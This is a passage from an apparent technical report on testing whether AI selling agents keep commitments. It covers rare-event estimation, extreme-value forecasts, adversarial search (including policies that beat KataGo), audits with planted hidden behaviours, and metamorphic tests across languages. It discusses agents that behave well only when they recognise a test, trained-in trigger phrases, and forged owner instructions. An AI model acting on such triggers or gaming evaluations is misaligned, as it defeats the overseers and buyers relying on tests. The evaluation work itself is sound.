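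Wu and Hilton used artificial test inputs, each a string of 21 to 34 tokens, such as random Spanish words or pieces of Python code. They drew most of the tokens independently of one another, which makes it easy to compute *p*(*s*), as importance sampling requires. Real buyers' messages don't come with known probabilities. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a separate model. In tests of a selling agent, that model would simulate the buyer and supply the probabilities. The estimate would then apply to the simulated buyers.

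The target event was a single output token, which an owner could block, but breaches that matter may take a whole conversation. Wu and Hilton note that testers can still define such a breach formally, for example by having another model judge the output.

They also propose using such estimates to get close to a worst-case guarantee. To catch a model that behaves well only during testing, testers could choose a distribution wide enough to give every situation the model might face some probability, however small, and estimate the chance of a catastrophic action under it. This is far out of reach for a price floor. There are 10^400 possible messages of 100 words, so at least one must have a probability of 10^−400 or less. Ruling out a single message that always causes a breach would require an estimate that small, and Wu and Hilton could check theirs only down to about 10^−9.

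Parulekar and Liu applied a splitting method to the same small models, distributions and range of probabilities in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026). Splitting is hard to apply to text because changing one word can have a large effect. They therefore made small changes to the final activations and used the target token's lead over the strongest other token as the score. To keep the changed activations realistic, they fit a distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, using one that makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does.

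Parulekar and Liu also changed how to judge an estimate. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined when a method returns exactly zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu's measure handles zeros without this step, and it has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

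The best method depended on how much worse low guesses counted than high ones. When both counted about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When low guesses counted as much worse, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat splitting because it tends to guess too high. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

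A buyer about to prepay for an order may lose the money if the estimated chance of non-delivery is too low, but only passes up a good deal if it is too high. The buyer should therefore prefer a method that errs on the high side, at least for large orders. The owner of the selling agent might instead want the least biased estimate, since a false alarm could lead to expensive retraining.

Splitting on activations may reach activations that do not correspond to any text a person could type. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as "not a formal safety-certification method". Their reference values are also unreliable for the lowest probabilities, because 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event.

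### Results on larger models

Two other studies from 2026 use ordinary chat models that are still much smaller than the leading ones. They estimate *b*(*s*) for a fixed question, where breaches are rare among the model's randomly sampled answers.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful questions, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. Similarly, an owner who tests an agent only once in each situation may miss a breach that repeated tests would reveal.

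To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples, the researchers built an unsafe copy of each model. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing. This made harmful answers much more common. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. To keep the sampled answers closer to what the original would write, they could also have the copy write only the first part of an answer and the original finish it.

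The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Testers could do the same with a selling agent by building a copy that agrees too easily, but they would need its weights. Angell and colleagues could not check the lowest estimates, such as 5 × 10^−12 for one question, because their 10,000 direct samples per question were too few to reliably estimate probabilities below 1 in 10,000.

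*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapts a method from 1990s simulations of how proteins bind to one another. The method is a form of splitting that works while the model writes. Testers start many answers with equal weights. After every few tokens, they pause and sort the unfinished answers into groups. They copy answers in the small groups and drop some in the large ones, then adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same. To estimate the probability of the rare event, they add up the weights of the finished answers that count as that event. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however testers form the groups.

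The choice of groups determines how much testers gain. Liu and colleagues tried the method on a toy model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories, and estimated how often one harmless opening led to a toxic story. Direct sampling put this at about 1.2 in 100,000. The best version, which grouped unfinished stories by the model's activations and later by a toxicity score, was worth about 2.2 times as many direct samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was worth less than half as many, and random groups did worse. Even with the best version, estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself.

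On Llama-3.1-8B, the three highlighted events had probabilities of 0.25%, 2.6% and 3.8%, which testers could measure directly. Each run used 1,024 samples. For the 2.6% event, the estimates varied between runs by about 0.5 percentage points, as much as plain sampling would with the same number of samples. For the 0.25% event, the method's estimates varied less than half as much as those from plain sampling, but five runs are too few to be sure of this improvement.

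For commitments, a more useful advantage is that testers can reuse the samples if the definition of a breach changes. If an owner decides after the test that vouchers count toward the price, an importance sampling estimate built around the old definition has to be redone, because the altered agent may never produce the newly included cases. Liu and colleagues' samples come from the original model, so testers can score them again under the new definition. Liu and colleagues tried this on the story model by lowering the toxicity threshold in steps. At the lowest threshold, importance sampling methods tuned to the old threshold gave estimates about 60% too low, while the versions of Liu and colleagues' method that grouped by activations were within about 2%.

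### Forecasting the worst situation

Besides the failure rate, testers may want to know the largest *b*(*s*) the agent will encounter, because a buyer who comes across that situation can keep trying until the agent breaks its commitment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this maximum from a small test using *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

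They convert each breach probability into a score, −ln(−ln *b*(*s*)), which rises as a breach becomes more likely. For many distributions, the theory implies that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If *S* is the share of situations with a score above ψ, then for large enough ψ

ln *S* = *c* − *a*ψ

where *a* and *c* are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For the worst of *n* future situations, they use the point on the line where *S* is 1/*n*.

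For example, suppose testers measure *b*(*s*) in 1,000 conversations with the selling agent. The top 1% begins at 10^−6, and the single worst conversation is at 10^−4. The exponent therefore shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between a 1-in-100 conversation and a 1-in-1,000 conversation. If the straight line continues, the exponent for the worst conversation shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of conversations, to about 2.7 for 10,000, 1.8 for 100,000 and 1.2 for a million. The worst of a million conversations would then have a breach probability of about 6.5%, although the highest in the test was 0.01%.

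Testers first need to measure those tiny probabilities. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing dangerous information, which takes a single run. Testers might be able to do something similar for an agent that closes a deal by filling in a price field in a fixed format. But if the agent reasons at length before it answers, the probability also depends on the reasoning, which testers would have to sample.

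These experiments used two large commercial models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and their base versions. For each of 19 dangerous substances, another model generated 100,000 questions asking how to make it. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of the questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. If the average error and the 72% within a factor of ten come from the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or so on average,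 so a single forecast can be badly wrong.

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues measured probabilities by sampling answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose a harmful option, such as one that would increase its own power, under different instructions from its developer. The average error in that probability was 0.05. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when nobody lists the options.

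Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on reworded questions in April 2026. Another model reworded each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model that would answer. Rewording alone often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and held out the other 70%. If *F*(τ) is the share of questions whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new questions has a probability above τ is 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*. They estimated *F* from the evaluation set and report that the forecasts for the held-out questions were reliable.

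This test was considerably easier than Jones and colleagues'. The held-out set was only a little over twice as large as the evaluation set, while Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 900 times as many questions as they had tested. Also, if Angell and colleagues assigned each rewording to a set separately, almost every original question had versions in both sets, so the held-out questions were hardly new. A similar test for a selling agent should hold out whole kinds of buyer.

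Both forecasts assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues studied only adversaries who don't adapt, and they say that real ones may change their questions in response to the model. For example, a buyer might reword an offer after each refusal and keep whatever wording lowers the price.

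## The case for adversarial search

A buyer who rewords an offer after each refusal is searching for a version the agent will accept, and some researchers argue that testers should run the same kind of search before any buyer does. On this view, a clean record in ordinary conversations is weak evidence about an agent that will face opponents, because opponents don't send ordinary messages. Testers need to know how well the agent keeps its commitment when someone capable tries hard to make it give in.

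### The search loop

In adversarial search, testers repeatedly propose a situation, run the policy on it, score how close the outcome came to a breach, and use the scores to choose the next situation.

Wang, Politi and colleagues used a search to produce opponents that talked agents into deals worse than no deal. The search starts with a few prompts for the opponent and generates several variants of each. Each variant plays several games against the fixed agent and is scored by the opponent's average profit. The best variants start the next round. Because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, the researchers then measured the winning prompt again in 20 new games.

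For the price floor, testers could use the same kind of score as in splitting, namely how far the agent's price came down. A prepaid order is harder to score because the agent either ships the goods or doesn't. Testers would need some sign of a near miss, such as the agent postponing delivery or asking for a confirmation it already has.

Replaying a fixed list of difficult messages takes fewer resources than adaptive search, but it misses weaknesses peculiar to one agent. *CART* (2026) compared the two methods and found that adaptive search exposed different weaknesses in different models rather than raising failure rates evenly. Testing against a fixed opponent has the same limitation as replay. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training cut the rate at which a buyer agent exceeded its budget from 7.81% to 0.20% against a seller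 who begged for a quick sale. That test did not measure how often the buyer would overspend against a seller who adapted to its refusals.

White-box access helps most when the agent refuses everything. A black-box tester sees only refusals and can't tell which message came closest to succeeding. A tester who has the weights can compute the probability that the agent would have written an acceptance, even if it is one in a billion, and use the gradients to search for messages that make acceptance more likely.

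### Learning where an agent fails

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, made the case for this kind of testing with two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall. Each situation was a different track shape, described by 12 numbers. In the other, the agent had to keep a humanoid body standing and failed if the head dropped below 70 centimeters. Each situation was a different starting pose.

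After nearly 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Random testers would have needed more episodes than the training took to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

Uesato and colleagues wanted a failure predictor, a network that estimates from the starting situation how likely the agent is to fail. It needed many examples of failure to learn from, and the finished agent produced almost none. Weaker versions of the agent from earlier in training had failed much more often, and the training process had already recorded those failures. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on these records and gave it the agent's stage of training in each case.

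A predictor trained this way may badly misjudge how often the finished agent fails, but it can still guide a search if it identifies the situations where failure is most likely. Suppose the probability of failure is *g*(*s*) × *h*(*v*), where *g* depends on the situation and *h* on the version of the agent. As the agent improves, *h* shrinks by the same factor in every situation, so the predictor can rank the situations correctly even if it gets *h* wrong.

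To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the agent only on the one the predictor rated most dangerous. If the agent did not fail, they drew a new batch. They did this for five separately trained agents on each task.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure with the predictor, median (range) | Episodes with random testing, median (range) | Median saving |
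|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3 to 11) | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 33 (19 to 56) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, this reduced the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For driving, the expected time fell from 2.7 hours to about a minute, plus 5 minutes of training.

They also tried rerunning the situations that had caused failures during training, which often found failures much faster than random testing. But one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still fell in others, so the reruns found nothing. An owner who rechecks only the messages that once fooled a selling agent could be misled in the same way.

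The predictor also made importance sampling more efficient. Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when testers choose situations in proportion to how common they are multiplied by the square root of their failure probability. If two tracks are equally common but one is four times as likely to cause a crash, testers should run it twice as often and correct for this afterwards. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, the team needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, and 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000.

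In another experiment, they tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so they could not use those results to choose among the 36. The version they chose with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one they could expect to choose with random testing.

This method depends on the weaker versions failing in ways similar to the finished agent. That is plausible for a skill that improves gradually. But an owner who wanted a selling agent to accept 80 in response to a secret phrase could train this in at the end, and the earlier versions would not show it. The method also needs the training records, and a buyer who can only run a disclosed policy doesn't have them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial testing provides no guarantees.

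### Beating a superhuman player without playing well

Uesato and colleagues searched only among situations that could come up in normal use. When the situation includes another player, testers can train that player instead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to play against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

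The researchers trained an opponent that could only place stones or pass, like any player. They had what they call gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Go programs like KataGo learn mainly by playing against themselves, but the new program played against a fixed KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a beginner would lose almost every game to a strong program, training started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

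Their first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a fixed rule to KataGo that prevented such passes, this opponent lost all 1,000 games.

Another round of training produced an opponent with a different trick. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, already enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

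The trained opponent loses even to amateurs and beats KataGo only because it has found a blind spot. KataGo's strength against nearly everyone else therefore gave it no protection in the worst case. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang, Gleave and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. A tester who sampled from those ordinary games would probably have concluded that KataGo almost never loses to a weak player.

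KataGo's developers later changed its training so that a small share of practice games began in the middle of this attack. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against an updated version that examined 32 positions per move. But the change had not removed the weakness. After more training, the opponent used a variation of the same attack to win 47% of 400 games against that version, with KataGo examining about 4,000 positions per move, although reaching that win rate took more computing.

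Wang, Gleave and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The rule against early passes fully blocked the trick it was written for, and KataGo remained vulnerable only because there are many other ways to lose. A price floor is simpler because a few lines of code can enforce it. Go is a closer analogy for commitments that no short rule can capture, such as handling every prepaid order properly.

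### Agents that negotiate and use tools

Wang, Politi and colleagues also asked whether they could use the failures they found to make a negotiating agent more robust. They collected the games with the worst outcomes, had the agent's own model summarize its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put these rules at the start of the agent's instructions.

In the game of splitting 100, the six agents averaged between −2.4 and −25 against the trained opponent without the rules, and between 1.6 and 9.3 with them. The latter scores are better than walking away but far short of the 20 that an equal split would give. The more relevant test is a fresh search against the improved agent. Preliminary results suggest that the agents did well in most settings, though a few needed further rounds of attack and repair.

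Customer-service agents have many commitments. In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that can use software tools to change bookings, return items or alter accounts. One rule for the airline agent is that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class.

Their tester can only chat with the agent. It first holds 24 exploratory conversations and notes any rules the agent mentions, since agents often explain why they refuse a request. A language model then writes tests for these rules. To reach cases the agent never mentioned, it also alters the tests using a list of 91 instructions, such as leaving out a required detail or approving only part of a change. The tester learns which instructions tend to produce usable tests. It favors those whose tests the agent passes, because a failure may come from a flawed test or an error by the model that judges the reply.

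This search aims for wide coverage more than for failures. Still, the tester wrote 1,176 tests across four kinds of service, and an expert confirmed 12 faults in the agent's behavior. Altered tests found 10 of the 12. The suites tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of the explicit rules. A tester should check both sides of the price floor, with offers at 100 and just below it, because an agent that refuses 99 may refuse every offer.

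### What a failed search shows

One confirmed breach disproves a worst-case guarantee. If testers talk the selling agent down to 92, an ideal opponent could get it to 92 or lower. If they never get it below 100, an ideal opponent still might, and the failed search alone doesn't show how low the price could go.

A search may fail because the testers looked in the wrong place. Testers who write to the selling agent in English will never find a breach that depends on a Portuguese invoice, however long they continue. Testers who send only single messages will miss a weakness that appears after forty exchanges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red-teaming, the usual name for this kind of testing, can miss whole classes of risk, and its results depend on who the testers are, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

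A search can also stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the score worse even though a much better answer exists elsewhere. Suppose pleading lowers the selling agent's price from 120 to 104. A forged instruction from the owner would lower it to 80, but only with the right wording, and early forgeries leave the price at 120. The loop will drop the forgeries after the first round and use the rest of its budget to improve its pleas.

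Under the rule of three, a search of 3,000 messages without a breach does not support a failure rate below 0.1%, because the messages are not independent draws from what buyers send. Testers can apply the rule to whole searches instead. If they run the same search 30 times from independent random starting points and it never finds a breach, they can be 95% confident that it would find one in less than about 10% of runs. This bound applies only to their own search method, so it does not cover a buyer who uses a different one. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats red-team results as evidence about the search that was run rather than about everything an adversary could elicit.

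Supporters of adversarial search accept this but reply that repeated failure by varied and capable searchers is still evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate its weight. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a search finds a failure if the system is unsafe, and *q*₀ the probability that it finds one if the system is acceptably safe. When *n* independent searches find nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

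[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

An adversarial search succeeds with probability *q*₁ against an unsafe system and *q*₀ against a safe one. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, one failed search divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A fixed set of test questions would need about 4,400 clean answers to do the same if it had to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. If *q*₀ is also 0.9, a failed search provides no evidence, because the search is equally likely to succeed against safe and unsafe systems. An attack's success rate alone is therefore not enough to judge its value as a test.

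For a commitment that must never fail, a sound agent has no breach to find, so *q*₀ is zero unless the scoring makes mistakes. The factor is then (1 − *q*₁)^*n*, which depends on how likely the search is to find a breach that exists. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the selling agent has a breach to find. If a search that would find 90% of breaches finds none, the buyer's estimate should fall to about 2.4%, compared with about 15% if the search would find only 30% of them.

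The power *n* requires the searches to be independent, and they rarely are. If a method always finds half of all possible breaches and never finds the other half, its first failure to find one halves the odds that a breach exists, and running it a hundred more times adds nothing. Supporters therefore insist on *varied* searchers, who are useful to the extent that they miss different things. For the same reason, the long public use of KataGo was weaker evidence than it looked, since thousands of people playing normal games are a weaker test than one person looking for a blind spot.

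Kaur identifies a harder problem with systems that can recognize a test. If a system chooses a single way of behaving once it infers that it is being tested, all the evidence depends on that choice, and more tests can't provide more information than the choice reveals. An agent trained by its owner to keep its price whenever a conversation looks like a test would defeat many different searchers at once.

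### Planting known breaches

Testers can estimate *q*₁ by giving searchers agents with known faults. They make copies of the selling agent and train a different breach into each, such as accepting 80 when a buyer mentions a certain charity. The searchers don't know what the breaches are. The share of breaches they find is an estimate of *q*₁. Testers can also include some unmodified copies to measure how often searchers report a breach that isn't there.

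In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it. Another model then investigated each version 16 times, making ten guesses about the hidden behavior at the end of each investigation. It was right in 35.5% of investigations when it used ordinary chat and in 58.0% when it used the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

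If a search for price breaches did as well as the best tool, finding none would divide the odds of a breach by only about 2.4. Ten guesses is also a generous allowance, and an investigator with one guess would presumably name a smaller share of hidden behaviors.

White-box tools performed worse than the best black-box ones. Some helped with the models that were easier to investigate, but one, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The weights can contain useful evidence that an automated investigator fails to use.

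The results also support using varied searchers. The investigator did slightly worse overall when it could read summaries of conversations from an existing auditing program than with chat alone. But with the summaries it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for chat alone. It identified undue concern for animal welfare less often with the summaries, in 37 investigations compared with 60.

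The main weakness of this approach is that planted breaches may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behavior in two ways, training some models on documents that described it and others on example conversations. With the best tool, the investigator was right about the models trained on documents more than 80% of the time, but the tool helped much less with the models trained on conversations. A detection rate for one kind of planted breach therefore may not apply to another, let alone to a breach that arose by accident or that an owner took care to hide.

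A planted breach also has to appear when it is triggered. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. Only 7 passed. Testers who counted the other 6 as misses would underestimate how well their search works.

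Lin and colleagues tried their service tests on 16 faulty agents, each with one rule rewritten. The tests caught all eight faulty airline agents but only four of the eight faulty retail agents. Two competing methods also missed the four faults that these tests missed, one of which concerned the accepted reasons for canceling an order. With only eight faults in each group, the 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate is about 69% for the airline agent and 19% for the retail agent.

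Their position was also easier than a buyer's. They wrote the tests from conversations with the sound agent and then ran them on the faulty copies. If they had started with a faulty agent, it would have presented the altered rule as correct in its explanations. A commitment such as the price floor avoids this problem because its condition is public.

If the owner plants the breaches, it can choose ones that are easy to find and so get a reassuring detection rate. A counterparty should therefore prefer breaches that an independent party has designed, with triggers that vary in rarity and kind. The searchers should report a detection rate for each kind, because an average can hide a kind that they always miss.

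## The case for testing the same offer in different words

Random testing and adversarial search both need a way to tell whether an action is a breach. A program can check the price floor by reading the price in the contract. But if an owner promises that its agent will treat every buyer alike, nobody can say what price a particular buyer should have got, so no single conversation shows whether the agent kept the promise. Testers can still put the same offer to the agent in different words and check whether its answers agree.

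The idea comes from ordinary software testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest means solving the whole problem again. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. Testers can therefore swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, they know at least one is wrong without knowing the true distance. They can also pick a point on the reported route and check that the distances to it from each end add up to the total.

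Chen and his co-authors noted that testers usually ignore a test once the program passes it. They wanted to use each passed test to build new ones that the program might fail. They named the method for the way new tests evolve from old ones.

### Relations for a negotiating agent

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines a *metamorphic relation* as a property that must hold across several related inputs and their outputs if the system is correct. To test an agent, testers start with a situation *s* and change it in a known way to get *s*′. The relation states how the agent's action in *s*′ should compare with its action in *s*. In the simplest case, the two actions should be the same.

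Here are six relations for the selling agent with a floor of 100, where vouchers count toward the price:

| Change | Example | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Currency or unit | A buyer offers 105 dollars, or 10,500 cents | The same decision, and any counteroffer converts exactly |
| Order of the issues | Price, delivery date and warranty, or the reverse | The same terms on each issue |
| Gain or loss wording | "An 80% chance that the parcel arrives by Friday", or "a 20% chance that it doesn't" | The same decision |
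| Language | The same message in English or Korean | The same decision and the same price |
| Names of the parties | The buyer signs as John Smith, or as Maria Lopez | The same decision and the same price |
| One offer split into two | 105 with a voucher worth 15, or 105 now and a request for the voucher in the next message | The agent refuses the voucher both times, because the real price is 90 |

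A relation doesn't have to require identical answers. If the agent accepts 105, it should also accept 110 when nothing else changes.

Testers can check a price floor directly, but comparing prices across wordings can also warn them before the agent breaches it. Suppose an agent that has committed not to sell below 100 sells at around 130 to buyers who write in English and around 102 to buyers who write in Korean. It has kept its commitment in both languages, but the gap shows that the wording affects the price, and a small further push would take the Korean price below 100.

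Some promises are about how an agent's actions in different situations compare. "The agent never sells below 100" can be checked one situation at a time, but testers can only check "the agent treats every buyer alike" by running at least two situations.

An agent that passes each of the six tests separately could still fail when two changes occur together, for example when a buyer writes in Korean and also splits the offer. Each change can be present or absent, so every offer has 2^6 = 64 versions, including the original. For each offer, testers could pick one of the 63 altered versions at random instead of testing all of them.

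### When the agent acts partly by chance

Zheng and colleagues point out that language models can answer the same prompt differently even on settings meant to remove randomness. One disagreement between two wordings is therefore only weak evidence that the wording mattered. If an agent accepts an offer with probability *p*, two runs of the same offer disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% if *p* is 0.9 and 50% if *p* is 0.5.

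Testers can run many pairs and compare how often the agent accepts only the original wording with how often it accepts only the new one. In a given situation, let *p* be the probability that the agent accepts the original wording and *q* the probability that it accepts the new one. The agent accepts only the original with probability *p*(1 − *q*) and only the rewording with probability *q*(1 − *p*), a difference of *p* − *q*. If the wording makes no difference, *p* = *q*, so the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely and each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. Pairs in which the agent gives the same answer twice don't help show which wording it accepts more often.

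Suppose testers run 500 different offers in two wordings each. In 18 pairs the agent accepts only the original, and in 4 pairs it accepts only the rewording. With 22 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of getting four or fewer heads is

(1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 2^22 = 9,109 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.002

Doubling this, because the imbalance could have gone either way, gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.004. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. The rewording lowers the agent's acceptance rate by an estimated (18 − 4)/500, or 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 4.6 percentage points.

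Pairing makes a large difference here. Suppose the agent accepted both wordings in 300 of the other pairs and neither in 178. It then accepted the original 318 times and the rewording 304 times. A tester who compared only these totals would get a *p*-value of about 0.36 and probably conclude that the wording didn't matter.

The test misses shifts that cancel out. A rewording might make the agent more generous about cars and less generous about phones, so that the 22 disagreements split 11 to 11. To catch this, testers need a control, which is to run each wording twice. Averaged over the two wordings, the chance that repeated runs disagree is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). The chance that runs with different wordings disagree is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the first from the second leaves

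(*p* − *q*)²

which is never negative, so opposite shifts can't cancel. If repeats of the same wording disagree in 6 pairs out of 500 and different wordings disagree in 22, the excess is 3.2%. This is what testers would expect if the rewording simply reversed the agent's decision in 3.2% of situations. But if repeats of the same wording already disagree in 20 pairs out of 500, the 22 disagreements are mostly noise, and only a lopsided split like 18 to 4 would reveal an effect.

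Checking all six relations also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the agent is perfectly consistent and testers use the usual 5% threshold for each check, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to about 26%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by six, to about 0.008. The result in the example would still meet that stricter threshold.

### Bargaining in several languages

The most direct evidence comes from changing the language of a negotiation. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four language models play 4,320 games against each other in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. The games came from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024). In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split 100 units of money, and both get nothing if they can't agree.

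Players accepted 93.1% of the proposals in English, 88.3% in Hindi, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. Only the Punjabi and Gujarati rates differed significantly from the English rate after correction for multiple comparisons. Proposers offered an average of 38 units in Punjabi and 43 in English. But in a game about selling an object, language had no significant effect on how the buyer and seller divided the gains, and players reached a deal at least 97% of the time in every language.

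Sinha and colleagues partly controlled for the wording of their instructions by repeating the ultimatum game with two rephrased instructions and one written in the target language. Acceptance in English stayed between 91.9% and 93.3%, and the rates for Gujarati and Punjabi remained lower. But the games in other languages began by telling the agent to speak and bargain only in that language, and the English games had no instruction about language. That instruction might have affected how the agents bargained, in addition to any effect of the language itself. Telling the English agents to bargain only in English would have separated the two effects. The models were also from 2024 or earlier.

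A study with newer models found a larger gap. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had Gemini 3.6 Flash play both buyer and seller in 12 sales based on Craigslist advertisements. Each sale took place in English and in Korean, with instructions that made the buyer cooperative, headstrong or neither, and with a seller who either did or didn't urgently need cash. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 432 negotiations, of which 430 were usable. The agents reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones.

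Nearly all of the gap came from two kinds of buyer:

| Buyer's instructions | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

Buyers opened with almost the same offers in English and Korean, but sellers later conceded more in Korean. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, the English price was on average about halfway from the buyer's private target to the seller's, and the Korean price was about a quarter of the way. The two sets of deals cover different sales, though, so this doesn't show that Korean gets buyers a better price. When the buyer had no special instructions and the seller was in no hurry, 32 of the 36 English negotiations ended without a deal. In 28 of those, the buyer treated its private target as a hard limit and walked away.

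Because some sales may be harder than others, Eom and Khandwekar treated the 12 sales, not the 430 negotiations, as the independent units. They calculated the gap in deal rates between the languages for each sale, then asked how often an average gap at least as large would appear if the sign of each sale's gap were random. Korean had the higher deal rate in 11 sales, and the languages tied in the other. Only 4 of the 2^12 = 4,096 ways to assign the signs give an average gap that large in either direction, so the *p*-value is about 0.001, or 0.004 after correction for the four tests they had planned. Testers who build 500 pairs from a dozen scripts should do the same, or they will overstate their evidence.

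When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, the gap was 13.9 points, with an interval from 0 to 28.7. They translated the agents' instructions along with the conversation, and they acknowledge that a word like "headstrong" may be stronger or weaker in Korean. Since the buyer and seller always shared a language, the experiment can't show whether the buyer's or the seller's use of Korean caused the change. For a disclosed selling agent, testers would want to keep the owner's instructions fixed and change only what the buyer writes.

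### Changing the appeal or the frame

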